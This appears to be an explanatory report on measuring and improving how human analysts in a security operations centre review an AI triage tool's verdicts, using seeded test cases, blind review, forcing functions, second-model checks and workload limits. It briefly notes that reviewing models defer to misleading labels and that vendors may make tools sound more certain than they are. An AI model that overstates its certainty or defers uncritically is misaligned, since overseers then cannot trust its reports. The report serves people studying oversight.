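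Time per decision is more useful for detecting bad reviews than for identifying good ones. An analyst who approves a benign verdict in five seconds cannot have searched three systems. But one who takes fifteen minutes may have been on the phone, and a senior analyst may need only one minute for a familiar alert. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent longer on malicious emails but did not catch significantly more of those the agent had flagged.

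Logs of which evidence the analyst opened measure actual validation more closely, although the analyst may open the wrong evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of ones that could have revealed those defects.

In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, AI models reviewed drafts that another model had written, some of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewing models corrected the error in all 20 reviews where they looked up a source line that exposed it. In the 16 reviews where they let an error through, they had never looked at such a line. A human reviewer might open the line and still misread it, but the result suggests recording whether the analyst opened the source that could have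 disproved the verdict, such as the mailbox rules in the accountant's case. Counting every click instead would reward analysts for opening irrelevant pages.

### Agreement and later discoveries

In a blind second review, another analyst investigates a closed alert without seeing the tool's verdict or the first analyst's decision. The SOC counts how often the two analysts agree. Because almost all alerts are benign, high agreement is easy to reach. If two analysts each label 99% of alerts benign at random, they will agree on about 98% of alerts. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be about zero here, so a SOC should report it alongside the raw percentage.

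The review has to be blind because shared advice makes people agree more. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Eleven saw the AI's findings immediately, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The first group agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.55 against 0.49), but their accuracy was almost the same. Blind reviewers can also make the same mistake independently, as nearly half of Bono's control group did with the harmless emails that looked suspicious. Blind review therefore identifies cases worth reopening when reviewers disagree, but it cannot prove that a verdict they agree on is right.

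*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discover each defect in an AI's work during review, shortly after it, or once the work is in use. A SOC could similarly calculate what share of the tool's known errors its analysts caught before closing the ticket. This measure leaves out attacks that nobody ever discovers, so a SOC with poor detection can still have an excellent score.

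### Planting errors with known answers

Seeded test cases solve the problem of unknown errors, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer. For decades, airports have used X-ray machines that can insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. The machine records a hit if the screener flags the bag and a miss if they let it pass, then displays a message that the threat was fictional or shows what they overlooked. Airports can therefore measure the catch rate during ordinary shifts, and screeners get feedback and regular practice at finding threats.

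The method also has disadvantages. According to the US Government Accountability Office, American airports switched it off after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because fictional threats might cause delays and panic, and began restoring it two years later. It also tests only the person reading the image. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried banned items past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered every step of a search, from the scanner to the pat-down, so good scores on projected images would not have ruled out such a high failure rate.

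A SOC could build a seeded case by copying an old theft like the accountant's and attaching a benign verdict and a plausible summary that omits the forwarding rule. Bono built the phishing trial's planted misses in much the same way, but an alert is harder to fake than an email because its evidence is spread over several systems instead of sitting in one folder. The sign-in log, mailbox records and ticket must be consistent, or the analyst will recognise the test. The SOC must also mark test cases in the execution service so that rejecting the benign verdict does not lock out a real employee.

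Planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones because someone has to understand an error before planting it, so *Counting the Bandages* warns that they may overstate detection. The most realistic test material is probably the tool's past misses that were discovered later. A SOC should also count how often analysts reject correct verdicts, since an analyst who rejects everything catches every planted error.

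Testing also changes the performance it measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so adding errors to the queue may make analysts more alert to real ones. That is a benefit, but the measured rate then applies only while the testing continues.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a SOC wants to estimate its catch rate to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. A standard formula gives the number of seeded cases:

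n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the expected catch rate and E is the margin. The SOC does not know p yet, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample size. The formula gives 3.8416 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 96.04, which rounds up to 97 cases. If the analysts catch 52 of them, the estimate is 54%, and the true rate probably lies between 44% and 64%. Halving the margin to five points roughly quadruples the sample, to 385 cases.

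At ten minutes each, 97 cases take about 16 hours of analysts' time, plus preparation. If each member of the seven-person team receives one case per shift, the SOC will have the result in two weeks. The true margin of error will be somewhat wider than calculated, because results from the same analyst tend to be similar.

Judging one analyst to the same precision would take 97 shifts, or nearly five months, and the analyst's habits may change in that time. After only five seeded cases, an analyst who caught them all could still have a true catch rate as low as 55%. Seeded cases are therefore much better for judging an arrangement than for ranking the people in it. Ranking would also give analysts a reason to warn each other about the tests.

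### Where the remedies have been tested

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which studies software developers, notes that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or uses artificial tasks. This is also largely true of research on remedies for weak checking.

| Remedy | Evidence from SOCs | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | No published test | Several experiments, with mixed results |
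| Required reasons | No published test | Indirect |
| Second human reviewer | In use, effect unmeasured | No clear benefit in a flight simulator |
| Second model | On sale, effect unmeasured | Experiments on drafts and code |
| Sampling closed alerts | In use, catch rates unpublished | Established statistics |
| Abstaining when unsure | One field study, without a comparison | Tests of general AI agents |
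| Workload limits | No published test | Data from patent offices |
| Practice without AI | No published test | Indirect |

### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

An analyst who first reads that the accountant is on holiday may never think of a stolen password. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical article, recommends that people record their own judgement and at least one alternative before they see the AI's. They should then ask what evidence would separate the two. In this case, the mailbox rules would be that evidence.

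*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment. Its 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click to request it. These steps, called cognitive forcing functions, were meant to make participants think before accepting the advice.

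| Help | Chose the right ingredient overall | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a forcing step | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who followed the AI's wrong choice from 64% to 48%. It recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than a short wait. Participants were paid online workers judging food, and they found the forcing designs more complex to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective interventions are often the most frustrating for users.

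*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Dong Yan, 2026) reports a larger effect from a randomised test of deciding before seeing AI advice. Trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, half of them with misleading AI advice. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first were right 53.5% of the time, against 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They copied the misleading advice completely in 26% of cases, against 47% for the other group. When the advice was right, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

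Half of the advice in that test was wrong, far more than a SOC would tolerate. If one verdict in 20 were wrong, a 16-point gain on those verdicts would raise overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, and a one-point loss on the correct verdicts would cancel it. The case for judging first in a SOC therefore depends on a missed attack being much more harmful than a needless investigation.

Experts may also stick to their first answer. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's findings, or about 5% of the findings where they disagreed with it. On the findings with the most reliable answers, they were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants.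 Judging first had no detectable effect on the time they took.

Forcing sometimes fails altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. Forcing worked least well for people who do not enjoy demanding thought.

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that makes document reviewers finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. It demonstrates the tool on one research paper but does not measure whether the tool improves reviewers' decisions.

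Requiring analysts to judge an alert before seeing the tool's verdict would take longer in a SOC than in radiology, because the evidence is not already on the screen. Analysts would have to investigate first, which uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save. The tool could fetch the logs and hide only its verdict, but a summary that includes only an innocent explanation, such as the accountant's holiday, would still reveal the verdict.

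A less demanding option is to hide the AI's verdict on a random sample of alerts, say one in 20, until the analyst has recorded a judgement. This also improves measurement, because the SOC can then count how often analysts abandon a right answer for wrong advice and how often they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. These are two of the four outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines. The SOC still needs to know the correct answer to count them, so seeded cases are the natural place to start.

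### Reasons and second reviewers

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a field in which the reviewer justifies the decision in their own words. An analyst who has to write "no forwarding rules created since Monday" must first look at the mailbox, or else make a false statement that somebody can check. The field would achieve little if it accepted entries like "looks benign".

The requirement to write a note has to apply to approvals as well as rejections, or it will discourage disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. At 240 decisions per shift, writing a 30-second note for each takes two of the eight hours. Analysts may also ask an LLM to write the notes, so a sensible SOC would require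 them only where a mistake could do serious damage, and would read a few of them.

A second reviewer might notice what the first one missed. Some of the practitioners interviewed already work this way. One engineer said that experienced colleagues cross-check an LLM's output by hand, and one analyst's team releases a playbook only after two people approve it. Two reviewers who each independently caught 54% of wrong benign verdicts would together catch 79%.

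However, two reviewers who read the same misleading summary are not independent. In a flight-simulator study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Each reviewer may also expect the other to do the checking. A blind second investigation avoids both problems but doubles the work, so it is practical for a SOC only on a sample of cases or for irreversible actions.

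### Checks by a second model

A second model can review every ticket without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. PwC announced an agent that does this for security tickets, and says that teams otherwise usually sample about 10%. Its announcement gives no figure for how many wrong verdicts the agent catches. Among the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed, using one model to check another was still mostly an idea.

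Language models can also rely too much on another system's output. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether models that audit software defer to another program's assurances, and tests remedies borrowed from research on people, such as making the model commit to an answer first. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that a reviewer who overrates the drafter will check less and let more errors through. It also cites a study of code review by language models in which removing misleading labels restored the models' ability to find faults, but warning them about the labels did not. A SOC that uses a second model to check the first should therefore give it the logs but withhold the first model's verdict and summary.

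A second model costs little to run compared with an analyst's time. But models tend to make the same mistakes, and seeing a second "benign" verdict could make the analyst even less inclined to check. Using the second model to choose which closed tickets a person should reopen avoids the second problem, because the analyst sees its verdict only when the two models disagree.

### Sampling closed alerts and admitting doubt

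Some providers already have people re-examine a sample of the cases the AI has handled. Analysts at the vendor Intezer evaluate a random 5% of all alerts, according to Tevet's *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*. InfoGuard's *AI Analyses in the SOC* describes a separate application, used in the company's own operations centre, that selects cases, guides the review and records the result. Reviewers there collect typical AI errors and use them to improve instructions and detection rules.

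Random sampling finds frequent errors well but is poor at finding rare ones. In the earlier example of a tool that dismisses 23,758 alerts a day, a 5% sample is 1,188 alerts, which would take 198 hours a day to review at ten minutes per alert. The tool wrongly dismisses an attack alert about once every six weeks, so the sample would include one such mistake roughly every two years and three months.

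*Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for deciding when review is unnecessary. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below q, an auditor needs about 3 ÷ q error-free audits. An acceptable rate of 1% requires 300 such audits, or 50 hours, and a rate of one in 10,000 requires 30,000, or 5,000 hours. Even 30,000 error-free audits would prove little in a SOC like the one in Illinois, where a tool that closed every alert would have an error rate of about one in 10,000. A SOC learns more about missed attacks from a sample that concentrates on important accounts, unusual alert types and doubtful verdicts, and that includes seeded attacks.

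A tool can also withhold its verdict when its evidence is weak or contradictory, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend. The analyst then has no answer to copy. This approach depends on how well the tool can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and overall accuracy does not measure this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one had to send 39.2% of its cases to people and the other 29.6%.

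In the university SOC, analysts closed most of the tickets the Companion labelled "uncertain" as benign, often because they recognised the kind of alert. An analyst has to decide what to do with an "uncertain" ticket, but can do so without investigating it. These labels also add work, so vendors have a commercial reason to make their tools' output sound more certain than it should.

### Limits on workload and practice without AI

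Most of these remedies take time, and a SOC can free that time only by limiting how much its analysts must review. At ten minutes per review, the seven-person team can check 336 recommendations a day. Any approvals beyond that will be reviews in name only, whatever the policy requires.

*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that less time weakens review. When a promotion reduces the hours examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and weaker ones. This happens even though examiners are experienced and others can challenge their decisions in court. The comparison with alert triage is loose, but analysts have at least as much reason to approve quickly.

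Pressing reviewers harder to check everything does not help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, four groups of experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

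When reviewers' workload is limited, managers have to choose between hiring people, grouping alerts and requiring fewer approvals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends letting the tool carry out an action without approval, within preset limits, if a competent reviewer would need more time than is available. Recording alerts that nobody can review as "closed by the tool, not reviewed" is honest, but it will show customers and auditors how many there are.

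Practice without AI addresses Bainbridge's problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, concerned about pilots' skills, encouraged airlines to have them fly manually when conditions allowed. A SOC could have each analyst work one shift a month without the assistant, which would give up about 5% of the time the assistant saves. Banstola and colleagues gave their Companion only to experienced analysts, so beginners kept practising, but the analysts who received it had no scheduled work without it.

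The assistant could also leave more of the thinking to junior staff. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that helps people notice how they are using an LLM, and found that they handed less of their thinking to it. It cites earlier work in which assistants that guided people without giving answers prevented the losses seen with ordinary help, but people who used them did no better than those who had learned without AI. One security chief in the interviews already uses an LLM to train new staff and certify their skills, and says they learn the job much faster. Such a certificate shows what an analyst knows, but not whether they regularly find a forwarding rule that no summary mentioned.

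Unaided shifts are more useful if they include seeded cases, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes. The SOC can then compare how many seeded attacks its analysts catch with and without the tool's verdict. If they catch far fewer when shown a wrong verdict, as in the phishing trial, hiding the verdict on some alerts may help. If they do equally badly either way, the SOC should spend its money on training and better evidence.
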